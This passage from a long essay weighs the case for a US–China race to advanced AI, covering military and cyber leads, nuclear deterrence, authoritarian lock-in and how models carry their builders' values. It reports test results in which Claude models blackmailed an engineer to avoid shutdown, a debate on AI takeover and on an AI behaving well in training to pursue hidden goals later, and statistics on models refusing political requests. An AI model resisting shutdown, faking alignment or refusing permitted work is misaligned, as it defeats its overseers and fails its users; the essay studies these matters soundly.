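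### What the lead is in

Bauschard objects to speaking of "the lead" without saying in what, by how much and for how long. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while another has AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. In his view, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. He would ask whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it beats the other side's countermeasures, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether it will survive the next model release.

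Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line and divides it into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It considers intelligence the most important, but thinks China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever has the best model wins permanently. The idea of a finish line is still influential, however, and Graylin sees it in the reasoning behind Washington's AI strategy in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

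Factories and energy limit how quickly a country can turn a better model into a stronger army. Aschenbrenner himself notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so the country with the best AI might not be the one that can build the most robots. Anthropic expects a government to field some new military capabilities within weeks. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, expects longer delays, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Both could be right, since an army can update targeting software far faster than it can build a fleet. The rival would also be improving during the delay, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI able to overwhelm today's systems might not be decisive against systems only slightly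 behind it.

A lead in economic growth looks more durable. If two economies started equal and A's grew by 30% a year while B's grew by 3%, A's would be about ten times as large after a decade. That gap would require B to go without comparable AI for the whole decade. If B began growing at 30% just six months after A, A's economy would end up only about 12% larger.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage, because they let a losing country destroy the winner's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He argues that even a country with an enormous AI-driven economy would face the same danger in invading a nuclear-armed rival.

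To escape this threat, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that gets through. Fearon replies that such a strike would need thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, hide launchers, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop.

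By contrast, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage of moving first is so great that the threat of mutual destruction no longer deters. This argument holds only if AI will overcome nuclear weapons, or if leaders at least believe that it will.

Fearon's case is the stronger one for the next several years, since the defender has cheap countermeasures and even a small failure would be unacceptable to the attacker. His case is weaker for AI far beyond human ability. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. Countermeasures also take time, and a very fast leap in AI ability might not leave enough. Deterrence protects a country's territory and vital interests, but not its share of the world economy or its say in how everyone else lives, so A could still shape most of the future even if it failed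 to conquer B.

### A six-month lead in cyber-offence

A short lead could matter most in hacking, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory built a much stronger system in January and no American laboratory matched it until July, China could spend those six months stealing secrets, planting hidden access in American networks, and perhaps disabling weapons or power grids.

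From July, American defenders would have a comparable tool. Such tools help defenders a great deal. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they averaged per month in 2025. Repairing a power grid would take longer than updating a browser, and some of the hidden access might survive. That would be a serious loss for the United States, but it would fall far short of permanent Chinese control.

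For the lead to become permanent, China would have to use it to attack the United States before July, despite the risk of war. The attack would have to reach American AI laboratories and military command systems, including those not connected to the internet. Mateusz points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and that the intelligence work behind such an attack is harder to automate than the coding. The damage would also have to last. Fearon expects the loss of command systems to be temporary, so China would need to follow up with missiles or overthrow the government. Throughout, the United States would have to be unable or unwilling to use its nuclear weapons.

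Suppose the attack succeeded and set American AI back by a year. China's lead would grow from six months to eighteen, but the United States could rebuild, and China would have to strike again. If it struck once a year with a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of succeeding every time would be about 35% over ten years and 12% over twenty. The odds might improve with each success, since China could use the extra time to build better AI. This is the best case for a short lead becoming permanent, and it requires China to attack a nuclear power repeatedly and succeed every time.

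### What this does to the case for racing

Someone who doubts premise 2 should put v, the value of B's success compared with A's, closer to 1. Suppose lasting control requires four things: the lead widens, rivals fail to catch up by copying or stealing the technology, the advantage works outside the laboratory, and the leader overcomes nuclear deterrence. If the first three each have a 50% chance and the last has a 20% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of lasting control is 2.5%. If B's success is worth nothing when its rule is permanent, as in the earlier lock-in example, and as much as A's otherwise, v is 0.975.

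In the earlier example, racing raises A's chance of being first from 60% to 80%, and the starting risk of catastrophe is 10%. With this v, racing is justified only if it adds less than half a percentage point to that risk. Someone 90% confident of each step would put the chance of lasting control at about 66% and could accept an increase of nearly 14 points. Most disagreement about racing could therefore come from different views of these steps, even among people who fear the same rival equally.

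If being first does not bring lasting control, a country can mostly recover from coming second. Some of the damage would still be permanent, such as deaths in a war or the loss of Taiwan's independence, and someone who cares mainly about the next twenty years could reasonably put v well below 0.975. But a country can reduce much of this damage without reaching advanced AI first or having its laboratories skip safety tests. Better-hidden missiles, backup communications and more secure power grids would all make a rival's lead less dangerous.

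## Whether a democratic winner would be better than an authoritarian one

Premise 3 is that the future is better if the preferred actor is first. When the actors are states, people usually compare the United States with China, and they often confuse three comparisons: between the two countries as they are today, between the two as permanent rulers of the world, and between either country and an AI that nobody controls. A person could reasonably think that America is much freer than China, that the two would be about equally bad as permanent rulers, and that either would be far better than an uncontrolled AI.

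### How AI could make repression permanent

Anthropic's paper warns that AI could free dictators from their dependence on human enforcers. Regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people often balk at extreme cruelty. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, also warns of AI-enabled repression and, according to Daily Maverick (2024), holds that AI's promise will not be fulfilled unless constitutional democracies prevail.

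Amodei worries most about four tools. Armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so openly. A personal AI assistant that had known someone for years could shape most of their opinions, and AI strategists could advise the ruler on how to use all of this. A revolt usually starts when people discover that others share their anger, and it often succeeds because troops change sides. Surveillance would make a revolt much harder to start, and a ruler who relied on drones instead of troops would not face such defections.

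A balance of power between states wouldn't protect the people inside them, who would have no powerful AI of their own. This is a problem for the case for racing, because if America is first but leaves the Chinese government in place, that government can still build its own AI later and automate repression. Amodei answers that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. An American victory would therefore help Chinese citizens only if America was willing to interfere in China. Aschenbrenner would offer Beijing a deal that includes a promise not to interfere, which would give up most of that benefit.

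The main evidence that AI strengthens repression comes from Xinjiang, where Anthropic says state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic expects better AI to make this kind of control cheaper and more pervasive, and says Chinese exports of the technology already help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Xinjiang is good evidence that a government will use such tools and that they extend its reach. But the region's camps and checkpoints still needed large numbers of guards and police, so it is weaker evidence that a regime could do without human enforcers, which no government has yet done.

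Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028, and American models lead in both. In the first, they are 12 to 24 months ahead, so abilities that appear in America in 2028 reach China in 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this with faster adoption and with cheap models that run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres across poorer countries. Anthropic's announcement of the paper describes the second scenario more darkly than the paper does, as an "authoritarian triumph" in which Chinese firms catch up with America and even overtake it.

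The paper therefore compares a long American lead with a short one. In the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant thinks the usual choice is between China reaching advanced AI 6 to 12 months after America and reaching it 3 to 6 months after. Permanent Chinese rule might be terrible, but a policy that lengthens America's lead from four months to nine gets the full benefit of avoiding such rule only if the extra five months would prevent it.

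### The two countries as permanent rulers

A case for an American lead can concede that the average person in a world under the Chinese Communist Party could have a fairly good life. That concedes a good deal if futures are judged by how well people's lives go. Central planning has failed mostly because planners lacked information, and superintelligence might supply it. During the Great Leap Forward, which ended in famine, officials who wanted to please Mao reported false harvests. An AI adviser might have less reason to lie. Even today, the welfare gap between Chinese people under the two systems is moderate by one measure. When people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, mainland China averages about 5.9 and democratic Taiwan about 6.7, and Taiwan's greater wealth explains part of the difference.

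On this view, the main loss under an authoritarian winner would be the moral progress it prevented. Over the past few centuries, peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to a small extent, animals have gained moral standing, often because dissenters were free to challenge what nearly everyone believed. The present generation is probably still making moral mistakes, and a government that nobody could remove and that treated its doctrine as settled might preserve them forever. If the future contains trillions of animals or digital minds (conscious beings that exist as software), a mistake about how to treat them could matter more than everything that happens to humans. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage but has been much more open to moral and political change, which suggests that the problem is the system of government, not Chinese culture.

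The West's moral record doesn't clearly support the argument that a democratic winner would be better. America has factory farms on an enormous scale, and a technocratic Chinese government might replace meat with efficient substitutes sooner than America, where they have become a political issue. Many Westerners believe in eternal punishment, which would be a horrifying idea to build into a permanent order, although some Chinese people favor endless punishment too. China also has its own moral traditions, including Mohism, which taught concern for everyone and judged actions by their consequences some two thousand years before the English utilitarians. But a society with bad values can still benefit from openness if it has people who can point those values out, and such critics are safer in America than in China.

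The Party's outlook can also change. Chinese leaders went from Mao's campaigns to Deng Xiaoping's markets within a few years, and Xi Jinping has since changed direction again. Yet Deng also approved the crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters in 1989, and most of the freedoms he allowed helped the Party survive. The Party's history shows that it will change almost any policy, but not that it would ever give up power. Mao's death also made Deng's reforms possible, and superintelligent AI doctors might keep a future ruler alive indefinitely.

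Such a ruler would be secure enough to relax control, as noted earlier, and could easily afford to be generous. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1% of it would be ten times what the whole world produces now. But entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control, and a state that gets its income from AI has less need for healthy, educated citizens. One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects China to share this wealth more fairly than the US would, because the gains from American productivity over the past 50 years went mostly to the rich. Another replies that Xi has campaigned against inequality but opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters could demand a basic income if AI took their jobs. The point about voters assumes that their votes would still count.

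### Who would control a democracy's AI

Even if a democracy reaches advanced AI first, its citizens' votes might not count for long. According to one leading theory, elites extended the right to vote because they feared strikes and revolution. AI workers and soldiers don't strike or rebel, so elites who relied on them would have less to fear. Rulers would stop needing the people they rule, which could make a dictatorship permanent and would also weaken a democracy.

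One participant in the discussion of *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* finds it naive to assume that "democracy" would control American AI. Whoever held power at the time would control it, and presidents, like party leaders, reach office partly because they seek power. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the usual safeguards. For instance, he thinks it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation held in public, and AI could use the recordings to infer citizens' loyalties. He ranks AI companies fourth, behind undemocratic countries with large data centres, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of an AI company.

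America starts from a better position. It has courts, a free press and regular elections, and it might hold several elections while AI is transforming the economy, which would give voters some chance to change course before anything became permanent. v depends largely on how likely these institutions are to survive.

Suppose a lasting democracy is worth 1 and a lasting autocracy 0.5, whichever country leads. If an American victory always preserved democracy and a Chinese one always preserved autocracy, v would be 0.5. Now suppose American democracy has a 60% chance of surviving and China has a 10% chance of becoming democratic. An American victory is then worth 0.8 on average and a Chinese one 0.55, so v is 0.55 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.69. In the earlier example, where racing raises A's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, the tolerable added risk falls from 10 percentage points to 6. An American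 who wants to justify racing should therefore care a good deal about limits on the president's use of AI.

### The view from other countries

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one of them asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse* cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval around the world. The essay accepts Anthropic's charge that China uses AI to repress and to hack, but accuses America of using it in illegal wars and of hacking foreign governments too. Its author, a citizen of an American ally, would probably still prefer an American victory, but can see why many people elsewhere would not.

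Whether outsiders should fear a Chinese victory depends on what it would mean for them. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes several possibilities: China might overthrow Western governments, gain so much wealth and prestige that other countries copied its way of life, or only become strong enough that America could no longer overthrow the Chinese government. Panickssery thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded because China isn't an aggressive nation. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* similarly finds Amodei's argument strange, since he concedes that the Chinese themselves would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic.

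These critics are right that repression at home doesn't prove a wish to conquer. But China has so far shown restraint while facing powerful rivals, and a decisive advantage would leave it without any. It could also do a lot of harm without conquering anyone, for example by selling a complete system of automated repression to any government that wanted one. Dissidents in Africa or Central Asia could then lose as much as those in Beijing.

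Foreigners can also become American more easily than they can become Chinese. America naturalizes close to a million people a year, while China grants citizenship to almost nobody outside the Chinese diaspora. If the winner's AI served the winner's citizens first, an outsider might prefer America to win for this reason, though one election could change its immigration policy. Someone whose country America has bombed or sanctioned might still put v above 1. That person would prefer China to win, and the same argument would then support China racing.

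### Human rulers and uncontrolled AI

The break-even rule counts permanent loss of control to AI as a catastrophe worth 0. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought on human and AI takeovers, discussed earlier, challenges that assumption. Davidson recognizes that we need to compare the character of the AIs and people who would actually seize power, not just the average AI with the average person.

Humans who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and some would be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that seized power would have done so despite training meant to prevent it, which Davidson thinks would mainly show that its developers had failed to make it obedient and respectful of limits. They might still have partly succeeded in giving it good values, so it could use its power in ways that people would recognize as good. It would also be less likely than a human dictator to make a disastrous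 blunder.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied in the discussion of the Forethought essay that this is correct only if AI is easy to align with human values. If alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to take over and likely to have worse values when it does, so a takeover would be evidence that alignment was hard. Hubinger expects alignment to become harder as developers train AI more heavily on whether it gets results. Another participant added that a clever enough AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behavior would let it act on them later.

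Other critics argue that even cruel rulers have a reason to avoid human extinction, because they usually want something from other people, such as love, admiration or fear. They add that survivors may eventually escape or reform the regime. One defender of Davidson's position replies that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, whereas a ruler with absolute power and funny, attractive, obedient AI companions might not bother to keep humans around.

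Nobody can test these predictions yet, but Davidson's conclusion depends on alignment failing in a particular way, where developers lose control of an AI whose values are mostly good. It also applies better to a coup than to an orderly Chinese victory. The Chinese Communist Party has tens of millions of members and has handed power to a new leader several times, so it is not much like a lone usurper, although advanced AI could help one of its leaders become one.

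If Davidson is right about China, the case for racing gets stronger, because losing control of AI is then less bad relative to losing to China. Suppose an uncontrolled AI and a Chinese victory are both worth 0.5, while an American victory is worth 1. The highest tolerable risk of losing control in the example then rises from 20% to 32.5%, which is also the limit for someone who thinks Chinese rule is no better than extinction. If American rulers would be just as bad, there is no reason to race.

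A trait that looks bad when the countries are compared with each other can also look useful when the alternative is an uncontrolled AI. The Chinese Communist Party's obsession with staying in power is a large part of what makes permanent Party rule so unattractive, but *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that it might make the Party quicker to stop an AI that threatened to escape.

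### A tolerable future and the best one

People who agree about how the two countries would behave can still disagree greatly about how much better it would be for one of them to win. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could reach is worth 100. Suppose also that either country could produce a safe, comfortable world that makes no further moral progress, but only an American-led world could go on to reach the best future, and it has a 20% chance of doing so.

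Anyone who wants only a tolerable future counts the comfortable world as a complete success, so v is 1 and it doesn't matter who wins. For someone who wants the best future, v depends on how much the comfortable world is worth. If it is worth 90, the American-led future averages 92, v is about 0.98, and the tolerable added risk in the example is about 0.4 percentage points. If it is worth only 5, the American-led future averages 24, v is about 0.21, and the tolerable added risk is about 17 percentage points.

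A comfortable world might be worth only 5 because comfort can hide terrible mistakes. Prosperous societies kept slaves for centuries, and most people in rich countries now eat animals raised in misery without thinking much about it. A far larger civilization could treat digital minds the same way, or leave most of the universe empty when it could have filled it with happy lives. But someone who thinks a world of safe, contented people is already close to the best possible would put the figure at 80 or 90. They might also doubt that a trillion happy lives are a thousand times better than a billion. This disagreement is about what makes a world good, so facts about China or America would not settle it.

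The result also depends heavily on the chance that a democracy would reach the best future. If that chance is 2% for an American-led world and 1% for a Chinese-led one, v is about 0.86 even when the comfortable world is worth only 5, and the tolerable added risk falls to about 2.5 points. Openness could also make the worst outcomes more likely. Shifting 1 percentage point of probability from the comfortable future to one worth −1,000 would cut the American-led world's average value from 24 to about 14.

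People who want the best future should therefore care about more than which country wins. In the earlier example, the comfortable world is worth 5 and an American-led world has a 20% chance of doing much better. Doubling that chance to 40%, perhaps by protecting dissent and preventing a few officials or executives from controlling the AI, would add about three times as much value as racing would, even if racing added no risk.

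## How far an AI would carry its builder's values

A winner's good values help the rest of the world only if they shape the AI or how people use it. Premise 3 assumes they do. Developers can train a system to act on certain values no matter who is using it, or they can train it to obey, in which case it serves the values of whoever gives the orders.

### Trained-in values and obedience

The values trained into an AI system depend on the people who write its principles, choose its training data and grade its answers. Anthropic sets out the principles for its AI, Claude, in a document it calls a constitution. In China, the state is also involved. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes 2023 rules that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

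A system trained to obey will do what the people in control of it order, so its developers' own politics hardly matter. At first those people would be the company's owners and executives, and later perhaps officials, if the government takes over the project. An American company full of liberals could build an obedient AI that a president then uses to spy on the opposition. Training the AI to refuse such orders would protect democracy from the president, but it would also let a few dozen unelected employees limit what an elected government could do.

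Control of an obedient AI passes to whoever holds office next, so an election or a coup can change what it is used for. Values trained into an AI last until someone retrains it, so they are more likely to be locked in, whether they are good or bad. A thief could use an obedient AI for anything, but would have to retrain one with firm values before it stopped acting on them.

Most current systems follow most instructions but refuse some, so how good A's victory would be depends on A's trainers, owners and officials, who could be very different people.

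### Differences between models from different countries

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they had the same model rate, on a five-point scale, how favorable the writer of each description seemed toward the figure. (Asking models directly for their opinions tends to give unstable answers.) Chinese models answering in Chinese described Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders more favorably. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably. One dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation across all models and languages.

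Models from the same country differed too. Output from Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, while output from xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, and their comparison of Chinese and English answers does not separate the effect of the language from that of the developer.

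To look for censorship, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five non-Chinese models, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the others at most 2.8%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of skill can't explain all of the gap on political questions. The study is observational, so it can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

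*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that changed only the country in each request. Chinese models refused 86.1% of political requests about China but only 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country. One of them, Kimi, gave detailed help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. The models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilize people in support of a government, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support. This matches research on human censors in China, who worry more about people organizing than about what people say. But Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were generally more reluctant about politics than American ones, relative to other sensitive subjects. The difference was not statistically significant, and it vanished when they left out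 two American models.

Chinese and American models look much more alike on subjects that the Chinese state does not police. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people. It reports that every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and that asking in Chinese or telling the model to play a Chinese person changed this only slightly. In *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025), Chinese and Western models both ranked truth above loyalty and the community above the individual.

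American models don't reliably take America's side. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses United Nations votes, places GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries. The models were biased against the United States taking power from other countries, and this was true of both Chinese and American models.

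*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) seems to contradict this. The paper compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a system that predicts text into an assistant, by making each model choose between countries in paired scenarios. At six of the seven laboratories, post-training shifted the model toward the developer's own country or region. Both findings can be true, since a shift toward home needn't be large enough to make a model favor home overall, and a forced choice between two countries can reveal a bias that doesn't appear in ordinary requests. Bladon and Bent's result matters more for the future because it suggests that developers can change which countries a model favors, whether or not they try. Chinese companies have had strong reasons to censor their models and few reasons to change how they answer surveys about fairness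 or family, but a government that expected its AI to run the world might try much harder to shape its values.

### Values that come from someone else

The builder's rival can also influence the AI. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that about 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a widely available training dataset, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They then trained Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 such documents. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Human judges also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Good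 Authority describes a later audit of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, in which answers in the local language favored those in power more strongly where the media were less free.

American models sometimes enforce foreign censorship as well. Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, nearly all of them American, by asking for criticism of various governments. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about countries with freer speech. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. The Board ran the tests from Australia, where such flyers are legal.

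Whether America or China wins, the other country would therefore still have some influence on the winner's AI. If developers mostly leave values to the training data, this overlap moves v closer to 1. The overlap does not change whose orders an AI follows, so a Chinese official could use an obedient AI to hunt dissidents even if it answered every survey as a Californian would.

### Political answers and goals

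A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square doesn't necessarily have the goal of keeping the Party in power. The refusal might come from a filter that the company runs outside the model. But *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Anyone who copies those weights also copies the censorship. Still, a model can learn to refuse during training without having any larger plan.

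Results from Liu and colleagues hint that these refusals are only a habit. Chinese models refused about 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95.2% of them as harmless, meaning that they didn't organize anyone. An AI that was skillfully protecting the Party would have reason to allow harmless criticism, because rulers can learn from it what people are unhappy about. The refusals look more like general caution about anything that might cause trouble.

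Evidence about an AI's goals would have to come from what it does when it has real choices. Researchers could give it months of work in a ministry, with chances to favor the Party unnoticed, and see whether it took them. Its answers to test questions could be a poor guide to its behavior, since a model that fails every censorship test might still do honest work in the ministry, and one that praises democracy in every answer might still help a coup if ordered to.

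### How reliably developers can instil values

Developers may fail to give an AI the values they choose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

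Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with a twenty-eighth as much data by training Claude on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. This training probably carries over better to new situations, since it was so unlike the test. But the result depended on a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution. When they left that step out, the rate rose to 19%.

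Good scores on such tests can also mislead. After training on scenarios like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as though some of its good behavior belonged to a character and not to the whole system. Anthropic was testing its own models, and declining to blackmail someone is a modest achievement compared with running an economy well. The results still show progress. Developers can instil some values, but they need many attempts and can easily believe they have succeeded when they haven't.

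Training an AI to obey doesn't avoid the problem of instilling values, because developers have to instil obedience too. If a very capable AI acquires neither good values nor obedience, the result would probably be catastrophic.

Milder failures also weaken the case for racing. Suppose B's success would be worth 0.5 if each winner's AI fully carried the winner's values, but each winner has only a 50% chance of instilling them. Otherwise, the AI is safe but acts on average human values, which produce a world worth 0.75 whoever built it. A's victory is then worth 0.875 on average and B's 0.625, so v is about 0.71. In the earlier example, the tolerable added risk falls from 10 percentage points to about 5.5. If A would have had an 80% chance of instilling its values by taking its time, and racing cuts that to 50%, the tolerable addition is only about half a point, because racing makes A's victory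 worth less even as it makes that victory more likely.

### An AI that acts for everyone

One could try to make the builder's values irrelevant instead of making sure that the right side builds the AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004), an early essay on what a superintelligence should do, proposed that it act on what humanity would want on reflection. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who writes its goals.

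Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so box B is Fred's "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. A superintelligence would study everyone alive and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

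The AI would then look for agreement among these predicted wishes and act where it found enough. Yudkowsky originally suggested that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. Where it couldn't predict people's future choices, it would leave their options open, and if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict at all, it would shut down safely. The procedure is only a starting point. If people would, on reflection, want a different procedure or no such AI, the AI would replace itself or stop.

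If A and B would both run this procedure on the same eight billion people and get the same result, v is 1, and neither side should accept any added risk to win. Yudkowsky tests the idea on an extreme case, al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence but are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist doing the same job. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would think if he were wiser, and include everyone else in the calculation. The programmers would want him to follow that advice, so they have a reason to follow it themselves.

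But someone still has to decide whose wishes count, as Yudkowsky concedes: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would start with humans alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Someone who thinks animals should count from the start would have reason to care who builds the AI. Infants and people with dementia raise similar problems, since it isn't clear what it means to predict what a six-month-old would want on reflection.

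The outcome also depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. Yudkowsky thought a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If each person in the minority cares seven times as much, the minority wins 70 to 60 when the AI weights preferences by strength, but loses 60 to 10 when it counts everyone equally. He hoped that different reasonable starting points would lead to the same result, because people could correct the procedure along the way, but he acknowledged that they might lead to several stable results.

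Reflection may also fail to bring people into agreement. Many moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes or on never having met the people concerned, and more knowledge would help with those, but others might survive any amount of thought. Two people could agree about what a chicken feels and still disagree about how much its pain matters. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which gives a later version of the proposal, limits the AI to what most people would predictably agree on after reflection. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but that would leave many other questions unsettled.

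Whoever held power when the AI was built could settle the questions that reflection left open. Suppose reflection would settle half of what matters, and on the other half B's rule would be worth 0.5 times as much as A's. Then v is 0.75, and the tolerable added risk in the example is about 4.7 percentage points. The proposal would roughly halve the added risk worth taking to win, but not remove the reason to race.

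Rivals might also agree to the procedure only because each expects to be proved right. The terrorists in Yudkowsky's example hope that a wiser humanity would convert to Islam, and they might try to stop the AI if it predicted otherwise. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but governments would then have strong reason to fight over who the judge should be.

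Finally, the proposal removes the motive to fight only if rivals believe that the winner will carry it out. Arbital recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, and a laboratory in a race has little chance to earn that confidence. Even if the laboratory succeeded, the Chinese government would struggle to tell whether an American superintelligence was serving humanity's considered wishes or following the president's orders. As long as it couldn't tell, it would have nearly as much reason to race as before.

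## Whether a winner with good values also needs a right to rule

Even if everyone could verify that the winner's AI served humanity well, some people would still object that nobody had asked them. Their complaint is about legitimacy, which requires that those in control have a right to rule that the people under them could accept. Whether rulers have that right is a separate question from whether they have good values or produce good results, because it depends on how they got their power and whether the people under them can contest it.

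Imagine a company that builds superintelligence, disarms every army without killing anyone, cures most diseases and pays everyone on Earth a generous income. Its directors are kind and competent, and nobody can ever replace them. The company has good values and gets good results, but it has no right to rule. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could always change his mind. Everyone on Earth would be unfree for the same reason.

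An elected government could use its AI to cool the planet and choose the temperature itself. Even if its voters approve and the choice is sensible, winning an election at home doesn't give it the right to decide how much rain falls in other countries, such as Nigeria.

Finally, imagine that nearly every country agrees to put superintelligence under a common body whose delegates the members can recall. Out of mistaken fear, the delegates hold back a cancer drug for ten years, and people die waiting for it. The delegates had the right to make this decision, but it was a bad one. The members can replace the delegates, whereas the company's subjects could never replace the company, but doing so doesn't help the people who have already died.

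People can disagree about what "could" means in the definition. On a loose reading, the company's rule is legitimate if reasonable people would agree to it when asked. That makes legitimacy almost the same as good values, because people would agree to most things that are good for them. Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar problem, since it relies on predicting what people would want on reflection without asking them. Legitimacy adds something to good values only if people have a real way to refuse.

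### One good among others, or a constraint

On one view, legitimacy is one good among others. An illegitimate victory is then worth less than a legitimate one that brings the same health and wealth, but enough extra health and wealth can make up for the missing legitimacy.

Counting the right to rule can raise or lower the break-even limit on how much risk racing may add. In the earlier example, v was 0.5 and the limit was 10 percentage points. Suppose A is a careful company without a right to rule, and B is an elected government with cruder aims. If lacking that right reduces the value of A's victory from 1 to 0.7, while the value of B's stays at 0.5, v rises to about 0.71 and the limit falls to about 5.5 points.

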